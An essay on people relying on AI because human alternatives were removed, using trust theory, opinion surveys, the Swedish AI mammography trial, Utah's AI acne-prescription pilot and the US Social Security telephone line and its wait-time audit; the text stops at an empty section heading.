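# Reliance on AI when the alternatives have been removed

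## Trust, reliance and the lack of an alternative

Reliance on an AI system means acting in a way that succeeds only if the system works. A doctor who sends a patient home because software found nothing on the scan relies on the software. So does a pensioner whose change of address takes effect only if a voice program interprets it correctly. Some people rely on such a system because they have seen evidence that it is reliable, or know that a regulator or a hospital has gathered that evidence for them. Others rely on it because an organisation has removed the clerk, branch, telephone line or paper form they used before. The two groups look the same in usage figures. The problem is older than current AI, since telephone menus, websites and fingerprint readers can also replace a clerk.

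Suppose a woman calls her pension office to say that she has changed banks, and an AI telephone agent that can update her record answers. If the office still runs a staffed line with a wait of about ten minutes, she may know this and stay with the agent, having used it twice without trouble. Now suppose the office closed the staffed line in the spring. She has read about callers whose payments went astray and would much rather speak to a clerk, but she stays with the agent because next month's pension will otherwise go to a closed account. The two calls can match word for word, and the office counts both as completed. Only the first is evidence, and weak evidence, that she finds the agent good enough, because in the second she had no other way to make sure she got her pension.

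Real cases often fall between these versions. A staffed phone line with a three-hour wait is no use to someone who can only call during a lunch break. People need an acceptable alternative, which is another way to get the same result at a cost, delay and risk that they can reasonably bear. Often this will be a human alternative, meaning access to a person with the authority to resolve the matter. A call handler who can only read out the program's decision does not qualify. Forced reliance is reliance by people who have no acceptable alternative to the system.

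### Reliance without trust

The moral philosopher Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trust from mere reliance by what one counts on. Trusting people means counting on their good will. Counting instead on their habits, their fear of punishment or their wish for profit is reliance without trust. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Later philosophers often took Baier to mean that broken trust always amounts to betrayal. The essay *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* corrects this reading by pointing out that Baier wrote of people who are betrayed "or at least let down", which includes much milder failures, such as a lost pension payment.

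Baier also described something very close to forced reliance when she wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." In her example, customers learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, but they may have no choice but to keep buying there. They now rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep the precautions in place.

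Trust in her sense does not require a choice. Nobody can look after everything they value alone, so everyone has to let some other people close enough to do harm, and a villager with one doctor in reach may trust that doctor completely. A narrower definition works better for comparing cases, because good will is hard to observe in an organisation and a program may have none. Trust here means willingness to depend on someone or something when one could have done otherwise. Earned trust is trust based on evidence of reliability, gathered by the users or by some body on their behalf. The villager's good opinion of the doctor may be sound. But she would have had no other doctor to go to if her opinion were bad, so an observer can learn little from her visits about whether she trusts this one.

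Management researchers also define trust mainly in terms of willingness. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed defining it as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the one trusting, whether or not the other can be monitored or controlled. They treated benevolence, along with ability and integrity, as a ground for trust rather than part of its definition. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, where trust involves willingness to accept vulnerability, whereas reliance concerns whether people act on the advice.

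Their experiment happens to show why an option to refuse matters. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain three AI advisors that answered everyday moral dilemmas, then asked which advisor, if any, each person would use for new, hypothetical tasks. Participants chose "none" 12% of the time when the task was only to consult an advisor, and 38% of the time when the advisor would act on their behalf. Without that option, every choice would have counted as a choice to use AI, and the experiment would not have recorded this reluctance.

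Engineers began studying the subject because of accidents with automation. In a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See described trust as an attitude, the belief that an automated agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. They argued that people should rely on a system as much as its capability warrants, since too much trust leads to misuse and too little leaves a good tool unused.

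*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured that fit with AI advice. In each, a person receives advice from a system and decides whether to take it. Taking wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. Without an alternative, people can still recognise incorrect advice but cannot act on that judgement. The woman on the telephone may notice at once that the agent has misstated her entitlement, but she can do nothing about it if no one else can change the record. An observer scoring her behaviour would find over-reliance, even though her judgement was sound.

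Raees and Papangelis note that someone who puts little trust in a system may still have to rely on it. This complicates the field's common practice of inferring "demonstrated trust" from what people do. The inference is reasonable in a laboratory where participants can turn the advice down. But if people can reach a service only through an AI system, the inference would count every user as trusting that system, even those who use it only because they have no alternative.

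### Luhmann on trust and confidence

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the German sociologist Luhmann (2000) based his account on whether a person sees an alternative. He starts from expectations that may be disappointed, most of which people never think about. People leave the house each morning without a weapon, and take a Sunday walk without wondering whether a car will leave the road and hit them. They neglect the danger because it is remote and because they do not know what else to do. Luhmann calls this confidence.

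Trust begins when someone considers the alternatives and goes ahead despite the risk, for example by buying a used car or leaving a new babysitter alone in the apartment. The buyer could have avoided the risk by going without a car. Luhmann adds that trust is needed only when the possible damage is greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise, the person can decide by simple calculation.

Luhmann speaks of risk when the possibility of disappointment depends on the person's own earlier decision, and of danger when it comes from outside, regardless of how likely the bad outcome is. Which term applies therefore depends largely on how people see their situation. A patient can regard a visit to the doctor as a risky choice or as unavoidable dependence on the medical system, and Luhmann thinks either description can be right.

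One state can therefore turn into the other. Confidence becomes trust when people can avoid the relation, or come to believe that they can. Luhmann suggests that elections turn confidence in politics into trust, at least for voters whose party wins. When the belief spreads that voting changes nothing, political trust turns back into confidence. The pension office is a small-scale example. While the staffed line was open, callers who considered the choice and picked the agent were trusting it. When the office closed the line, it ended that trust for all callers, including those who had been happy with the agent.

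People also respond to disappointment differently in the two states. When confidence fails, they attribute the failure to outside causes, but when trust fails, they have to consider their own decision to trust as a cause and may come to regret it. Luhmann offers no measurements for this, and he grants that a conceptual distinction is not yet an empirical theory. Baier's work suggests a qualification, because people who feel let down are usually angry at whoever let them down. The buyer of a bad car can both resent the dealer and regret the purchase, but only the regret depends on having had a choice. Luhmann expected the effects on the system to differ too, with people who lose trust withdrawing and people who lose confidence becoming alienated, possibly with no immediate effect on the system.

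Forced reliance does not fit well into Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust. The woman who calls after the closure is not confident, because confidence means not considering the alternatives, and she has thought about them a great deal. It is also hard to call her trusting. A literal reading of Luhmann might allow it, because he says that a person can always avoid a risk by giving up the benefit that goes with it, and she could give up her pension. But she would then be unable to pay her rent, whereas a couple who do without a babysitter lose only an evening out. The word "acceptable" in the definition of an alternative has to capture this difference, and people will disagree about which alternatives are acceptable. Whether she consents by staying on the line is a separate question.

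Luhmann comes closest to describing the caller's situation when he writes about taking part in large systems such as the economy or politics. He says people there have "no choice of opting in or opting out" and can only feel unhappy and complain. But his examples are general conditions of modern life that no one in particular decided on, whereas a telephone line closes on a particular date because a manager approved it. In Luhmann's terms, the office took a risk and the caller was left with a danger. If her payment goes astray, she has a fairly specific reason to blame the office and no reason to blame herself.

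### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Hatherley (2020) argues this in *Limits of trust in medical AI* with two stories. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month and plans a burglary around her habit. Brendan, in worse pain than usual from a chronic illness, makes an appointment with the doctor who has supported him for fifteen years. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane.

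Hatherley's explanation is partly about motive. In the accounts of trust he surveys, including Baier's, the trusted person must have good will toward the other or take the other's interests to heart, and a program has no motives. He cites the political scientist Russell Hardin, who would not trust even an automaton built to discover and serve his interests, although he might come to rely on it heavily. The explanation is also about obligation. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on a duty and deserves blame for neglecting it. If software misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, blaming the software makes no sense, and people hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Hatherley would therefore drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" and speak of reliable AI.

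The point about blame already provides much of the reply. Hatherley discusses only trust between people and expressly sets aside trust in institutions, yet an institution stands behind nearly every AI system that people encounter at a hospital, bank or benefit office. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) discusses the view that trust in machines is a category mistake, and also quotes an example about medicines. A patient who takes a prescribed drug trusts the doctor's judgement, the companies that made the drug, and the systems of care and control around them, without needing to consider whether the drug itself has good intentions.

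In their own example of distrust, a health insurer uses a scoring system to estimate a person's future illnesses and raises the premium accordingly. Even if independent agencies had certified that the system met every requirement, the customer would still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate the risk. No change to the software's design can remove that incentive.

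This reply works where an organisation does answer for the system. But it only shifts the caller's difficulty to the organisation, because she cannot choose her pension office now and could not when clerks answered the telephone. Back then, though, she dealt with a person who had some discretion and might notice that a payment had lapsed and put it right. Baier thought this kind of discretion typical of trust, in which one person leaves something valuable in another's care and the other judges how best to look after it. Institutions also start with little public trust. Gallup reports that most Americans in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey expressed little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, and that trust in businesses to use it responsibly had declined.

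### What surveys show about use and trust

Large surveys confirm that people's use of AI does not always match their trust in it, but provide less evidence about why. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne team worked with the consulting firm KPMG, which helped fund the study, but the team kept control of the research. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), a companion summary by the same researchers, explains that willingness to trust included being willing to rely on a system's output or share information with it.

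| Share of respondents who | All countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| intentionally use AI on a regular basis | 66% | 58% | 80% |
| are willing to trust AI systems | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| accept the use of AI | 72% | 65% | 84% |

If 66% of respondents use AI regularly and 46% are willing to trust it, at least 20% use it regularly without being willing to trust it. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 19% in advanced economies and 23% in emerging ones. The true figures could be much higher, since some people who are willing to trust AI may rarely use it.

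Most of this gap probably has causes other than closed counters. Respondents thought better of AI's technical ability than of its safety, security and effects on society, and Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people use it to improve their performance despite these wider worries. There were some signs of pressure, as half of employees felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI, and more than three-quarters of students had at some point felt unable to complete their work without it. Neither finding shows that an alternative had been removed. The study could also miss forced reliance on AI by telephone, because the question was about intentional use. Someone who encounters AI only when it answers the pension office's phone might truthfully report no intentional use.

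In a newer study with Microsoft, Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern, while adoption and trust vary widely. Frequent users generally trusted AI more, but in the United States 68% of daily users said they were worried. In an interview for Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026), Diego-Rosell called causality the biggest unanswered question. Experience may make people more comfortable with AI, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it.

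Both explanations assume that people decide for themselves how much to use AI. Where an employer or a public office decides, use can rise with no change in trust. Diego-Rosell also pointed out that the only kind of trust Gallup measured was trust in AI to give accurate information. That is quite different from being willing to depend on it. The woman in the example may well believe that the agent gets most calls right and still want a clerk in case it gets hers wrong.

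AI use keeps growing, but opinion has not become more favorable everywhere. The WIN World AI Index, covered in Research World's *Trusting the Machine, Fearing the Consequences* (2026), puts adoption at 74%, up from 62% a year earlier, based on nearly 40,000 interviews in 44 countries. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. To separate trust from forced reliance, an interviewer would have to ask people whether they could have done the task another way, and whether they would have.

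### Three questions for each case

For a particular service, the answer is often in documents such as closure notices, trial results and published rules on who may still apply on paper. Three questions help to find it.

1. What alternative existed, and who removed it? A pension office that closes its staffed line has made a decision, and someone can demand the reasons for it. Elsewhere an alternative decays without any announcement, as waiting times grow until nobody can use it. And sometimes there was none to begin with, so that the new system gives people a service they never had.

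2. What evidence of reliability existed by then? The date matters as much as the content. If the office tested the agent while clerks were still answering, it could have kept the clerks on after a bad result, and callers had grounds for earned trust. If it began to count errors only after the closure, the callers served as test subjects with no way to decline. It also matters who did the counting, and whether they looked at difficult calls or only at the average one.

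3. Who could still avoid the system? Closures rarely reach everyone equally. A caller with an accountant, a car or a patient daughter may have another way to get the bank details changed, while her neighbour has only the telephone. The same agent can have one woman's trust and the other's forced reliance on the same afternoon.

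## AI tested before it replaced people: Swedish breast screening and Utah prescriptions

Researchers in Sweden tested an AI system for breast screening while the radiologists it might replace were still doing the work. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software assigned each breast X-ray to either one or two radiologists. The researchers then counted the cancers diagnosed over the next two years. In Utah, a company that uses AI to prescribe acne treatments plans to withdraw doctors' checks in stages, which means much of the evidence will come during the withdrawal.

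### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because the second reader catches some cancers the first one misses. Several countries find this hard to sustain because they have too few experienced breast radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, a neural network called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized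 trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. The AI therefore replaced only the second radiologist, and only for scans it scored 1 to 9.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting only the cancers found at screening would leave out the ones that readers missed. Some interval cancers grow quickly and could not have been seen at screening, but the number should rise if single readers were missing more tumours.

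*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
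| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, each scan was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice.

The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the difference is roughly 82 women against 93, which chance could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. The evidence that AI-supported reading catches a larger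 share of cancers is stronger, since a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

Detecting more cancers can also do harm if the extra cancers would never have made anyone ill. In this trial, most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). Deaths were not the trial's main outcome, and a difference in deaths would take much longer to appear.

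*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in the Swedish trial. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was enough to show that detection had not dropped. If it had dropped, the programme would still have had radiologists reading in pairs for half the women in the trial.

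### Trust earned on the women's behalf

The women did not judge the AI themselves and could hardly have done so. A woman who receives a clear result cannot tell whether the radiologist overlooked something. Experience would not have taught her much either, because fewer than 2 in 1,000 women in either group had an interval cancer. Nearly all the women would have been equally satisfied with both methods even if one had been considerably worse, and only someone who followed tens of thousands of them could see a difference.

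Researchers did that for them, and regulators had also reviewed the software. Transpara has approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Trust can be earned on people's behalf in this way. A screening programme that adopts the Swedish method could have kept two readers but has good evidence for using one. A woman who attends can rely on that evidence without understanding it, much as she already does with the X-ray machine.

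The woman being screened has less choice than the programme does. She cannot insist on a second radiologist, and skipping screening is a poor alternative, so her reliance on the AI is forced. But the pension caller's case should worry people more, because she lost a clerk she could have chosen to speak to, and the line may have closed before anyone counted the agent's errors. The woman at the screening clinic never chose who read her scan. The second radiologist was a safeguard she didn't see, and the trial gave good reason to think that the AI could take over most of that work without making her less safe. She may still object for reasons other than accuracy, such as wanting two people to look at her scan.

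### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla Health's year-long pilot began on October 5, 2026. Adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne can pay $4.99 for a subscription, enter their health information and upload photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI analyses the photographs and can recommend only approved creams and gels. The state's conditions, listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, exclude pills and require the system to block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

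For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and physicians review them afterwards. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, says this second stage covers the first 500 prescriptions, while KSL reports that it covers about 500 further patients. After that, physicians check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The state instead describes two physicians independently approving each prescription in the first stage and a monthly sample of at least 10% in the last.

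Before the company can move on, it must complete the required number of cases, physicians must agree with the AI in at least 95% of them, and the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", meaning a condition such as pregnancy that rules out a prescription. If a severe adverse event occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

Nolla also had some evidence before the launch. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations. Both figures come from Nolla, which sells the subscription. Utah plans to have outside auditors and academic health organisations examine the decision logs, which would make later figures more credible.

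The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for the company but expressly withholds any endorsement. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. The pilot exists partly to find out whether the app is reliable, so a patient who assumes the state has already found it reliable is mistaken.

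Nolla's patients, however, have more alternatives than the women in Sweden. They can see a dermatologist instead, and the company must let them speak to a physician by video or telephone, free of charge, at any hour. For some, a dermatologist may be too expensive or the wait too long, but the app did not cause these problems and may be their first workable route to treatment. The pilot gradually removes the physician's check on each prescription, a safeguard that patients do not see, like the second radiologist in Sweden.

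### What 100 cases can miss

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 1 case out of 200. If the cases are independent, the chance that 100 in a row are free of serious error is 0.995^100, or about 61%. Even physicians who caught every serious error would more likely than not finish the first stage without seeing one.

| True rate of serious error | Chance of seeing none in 100 cases | Chance of seeing none in 500 cases |
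|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 50 | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives roughly the highest error rate that still fits the evidence, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 error-free cases and 0.6% after 500. The first stage is therefore good at exposing a badly broken system but poor at distinguishing a safe system from one that seriously harms a patient every few hundred cases. It does protect those first 100 patients, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before it goes out. The Swedish trial had to be so large because interval cancers are also rare. With 100 women in each group, the researchers would probably have found none.

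An AI can also pass the agreement threshold by chance. If physicians would disagree with it in 7% of cases over the long run, it still has about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 cases. Utah expects a company to show its results over hundreds of cases, which lowers that chance. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a physician and the AI can make the same mistake, and two good physicians can choose different creams. Utah has an earlier pilot in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to the state's slides, reviewers in that pilot agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is more useful than a percentage alone because it shows how much disagreement is normal.

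The assumption that cases are independent is probably too generous as well, because software tends to repeat its mistakes on the same kind of patient. Suppose the AI confuses a certain skin condition with acne, and 1 patient in 50 has that condition. There is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it, in which case physicians checking those patients could not catch the error.

Doctronic's pilot had a version of this problem. It covered 192 drugs (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*) and originally could leave full review after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The state has since changed the rule to require 250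 prescriptions for each group of medications. For a third pilot, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, it requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 cases and 99% on the next 1,000 (TechRepublic, *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*).

Utah can reasonably require less evidence for acne creams, because a wrong choice usually does little harm and a patient can stop using the cream. The state's stated policy is to require more evidence as the possible harm grows.

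Sampling in the final stage does find rarer errors, but slowly. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked a random 10%, they would again see 100 cases a month. If 1 case in 200 had a serious error, the physicians would still have about a 5% chance of having found none after six months. By then the AI would have made around 30 such errors. Patients' complaints might reveal some of them sooner, particularly if the harm is visible on the skin.

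### Whether the results carry over

Even a very large trial tests one version of a system, on one population, over one period, and the software changes fastest. In Norway, researchers compared Transpara 1.7, the version in the Swedish trial, with the newer version 2.1 on past mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. This update looks like an improvement, but the next one might not be, and the written rule would stay the same either way.

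Results from other places are encouraging but weaker. Two studies cited in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI, compared with 29% in Sweden, but neither used random assignment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of those gains. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI read the scans independently of two radiologists. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, against 250 for the two radiologists, which supports replacing the second radiologist with AI. But the AI in that study could send a scan for discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it, whereas in the Swedish MASAI trial it mainly determined how many radiologists would read each scan. The success of one arrangement is therefore only indirect evidence for the other.

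The Swedish result could also weaken over time. Radiologists who spent years reading in pairs may be better at reading alone than later radiologists who have always had software marking the suspicious areas.

A programme can answer most of these doubts if it keeps measuring its results. It could send a random share of low-scoring scans to a second radiologist who does not know the score, and learn within weeks how many cancers the first radiologist had missed. Interval cancers are a better measure of harm but take two years to count, so the programme needs both measures. Before installing a new version of the software, it could test that version on stored scans with known outcomes, as the Norwegian researchers did. It should also check the results for separate groups of women, since a good average can hide a bad result for some of them. In the Swedish trial, the gain in sensitivity held across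 ages and levels of breast density.

Nolla could repeat the full physician review whenever it changes its model or its list of treatments, and check more than 10% of the prescriptions written for unusual patients. These checks are useful only if someone can act on a bad result. Utah can order a return to full review as long as Nolla still has enough physicians to do it. A screening programme that has dismissed its second readers would need years to train new ones.

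## Telephone help from tax and benefit agencies in the United States and Britain

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to about 75 million people. In April 2025, while thousands of its employees were leaving, it put an AI voice program on its national telephone line. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, closed a helpline for the summer of 2023 and directed callers to its website, which mostly doesn't use AI. Both agencies still have staff who answer the telephone. The dispute in each country is over whether callers can reach those staff and whether the agency deliberately made that harder.

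### Fewer staff and an AI voice program

The Social Security Administration (SSA) announced in February 2025 that it would cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. By the following January, about 7,500 people, or 13% of the staff, had left, and the agency had fewer employees than at any time since 1967. The January figures come from *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (Romig and O'Connor, 2026), written for a left-leaning research institute in Washington. More than 3,000 of those who left had helped visitors at local offices or callers to the national number.

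Much of the new telephone technology is not AI. A cloud-based phone system, in use since August 2024, can hold up to 40,000 callers in some of its queues, whereas the old system became overloaded at about 12,000 in total. The new system offers a callback when the expected wait is longer than five minutes, and callers can also use automated menus to order a replacement Medicare card or check on a claim. AI is used in the voice program, which asks callers what they need and gives prepared answers to 74 common questions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The program seems to use AI mainly to work out which question a caller is asking.

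Former officials say that SSA launched the program too early. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that staff had tested such a program but wanted to clean up the policy information behind it before release, so that its answers would be consistent and accurate. She said her successors preferred to go fast and fix it later. This is one side's account, since she served the previous administration and SSA did not reply to the reporters' questions. But SSA has published no test of the program comparable to the Swedish screening trial.

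AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 calls that AARP staff made to the line in autumn 2025. On some calls, the program could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. When asked how to estimate a benefit, it first recommended the agency's website in general terms and mentioned only on the second attempt that the site gives estimates. Kristen Dama, a legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia, said the program had improved dramatically since its launch, but some of her clients still found that it hung up on them after classing their question as answered.

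Callers can say "agent" to ask for a person, so human help is still available to anyone who knows the word and can wait. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town who needed to give SSA new bank details, was in nearly the same position as the pension caller with the closed bank account. She called her local office and the national line repeatedly without reaching anyone, and says the callback she requested never came. She could not get into her account on the website because it did not recognise her middle initial. Her payments were paused, and her only remaining option was an office in Anchorage, a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away, until a US senator's staff intervened. The AI may have played no part in her difficulties. She nominally had four ways to reach the agency, but none was an acceptable alternative to the others.

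### How many calls automation handles

Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month to the Social Security Administration in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), up from about 300,000 the year before. The real increase was probably smaller. The agency's Office of the Inspector General found that until April 2025 the agency had counted automated responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's address was counted twice.

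A table that the Social Security Administration prepared for a letter to Senator Collins allows a rough correction. The table covers October to April in each fiscal year.

| October to April | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National line: callers served by staff | 16.3m | 17.5m | 22.9m |
| National line: callers served by automation | 6.7m | 24.7m | 13.2m |
| Local offices: callers served by staff | 14.7m | 15.3m | 11.8m |
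| Local offices: callers served by automation | 0 | 1.4m | 5.7m |
| Local offices: visitors | 18.6m | 17.7m | 16.9m |

Automation on the national line handled 34.7 million calls in fiscal 2025. Of these, 24.7 million came through April, leaving about 10 million for the five months after SSA corrected its method, or 2 million a month. The table also lists nearly 1 million a month for the earlier year, not 300,000. Automated calls therefore grew between twofold and sevenfold, well short of the tenfold increase in the audit. These totals include both the older menus and the AI program, and nobody has published a separate figure for the AI.

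It is also unclear how many of these callers got what they needed. SSA counts callers as served by automation if they got a response and never went through to an employee, so the total may well include people who heard an irrelevant answer and hung up.

### The audit of December 2025

The inspector general's audit began with a disagreement between Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the staff cuts, and Frank Bisignano, commissioner of the Social Security Administration (SSA), over how long callers waited. Warren doubted the agency's published figures. The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from SSA's telephone data and concluded that the published ones were accurate and that service had improved during the year. SSA announced these findings in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025).

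According to the same audit, automation handled 35 million of about 94 million calls to the national line, employees handled 33 million, and about 25 million ended without service. Some callers hung up while on hold, missed their callback, or heard a message telling them to try later. Others never got a callback, because SSA cancels any still outstanding at the end of the day. The figures are for calls rather than people, and someone who fails to get through will often try again. Busy messages were most common in March 2025, when 29% of callers trying to reach staff heard one.

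The auditors credited the improvement to the new phone system and to moving staff. The timing suggests that moving staff was the main cause. The number of employees available for the national line fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025. In July the agency began lending the line about 1,000 people a day from local offices, and within a month the average speed of answer, its main published measure of waiting, fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. The AI program had been answering calls since April. It may have helped by taking simple questions out of the queue, but calls were also falling in the spring after a surge that SSA attributed to a new law on benefits, so the program's effect is hard to isolate.

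SSA knows more about callers who reached a person than about those who didn't. Only callers who had spoken to an employee could take its survey, and 87% of those who responded said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. People who dealt only with automation could leave comments on the agency's website, and staff reviewed transcripts of automated calls. Transcripts can reveal a wrong answer, but they rarely show whether a caller who hung up was satisfied. This problem arises wherever people cannot easily take their business elsewhere.

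### How long callers waited

The published average speed of answer was 15.9 minutes in fiscal 2025. Staff spoke to 33.1 million callers that year, of whom 9.3 million had stayed on hold and 23.8 million had accepted a callback. Callers who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. SSA counts a caller who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, so the average comes out at:

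(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 16.6 minutes

That is close to the published figure. Callers who chose a callback in fact waited an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes for it. Counting that time in full gives:

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 111) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 96 minutes

The audit gives a slightly shorter average for callbacks, 108.6 minutes, which would lower the result to 95 minutes. Either way, the average wait to speak to a person after asking for one was about six times the published figure.

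Waiting for a callback is less of a burden than holding, because people can cook or work while they wait. If a minute of waiting for a callback is a quarter as bad as a minute on hold, the average wait is equivalent to about 37 minutes on hold. If it is half as bad, the average is about 56. Counting it as no burden would be wrong for almost anyone, because SSA didn't estimate when the callback would come and gave up after three unanswered attempts. A retired man at home might hardly mind, while a nurse who cannot take calls on the ward might prefer to hold during her break. These averages exclude people who hung up, typically after 22 to 38 minutes.

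Whichever measure one prefers, waits became much shorter during 2025.

| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait for callers who stayed on hold | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |

Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff ran their own test in June 2025, before SSA moved people from the local offices. Her office reported that more than half of about 50 calls never reached a person, and that the rest took 102 minutes on average. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the callers worked for a political opponent. The inspector general's average for callers on hold that month was lower, at 64.5 minutes, but still far above the 13.3 minutes SSA published.

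A draft of the audit included a "total wait time" of between 46 minutes and just over two hours. The passage was removed after the agency reviewed the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted by Common Dreams. Readers can still estimate a similar range from the monthly figures in the final version.

### The results for 2026

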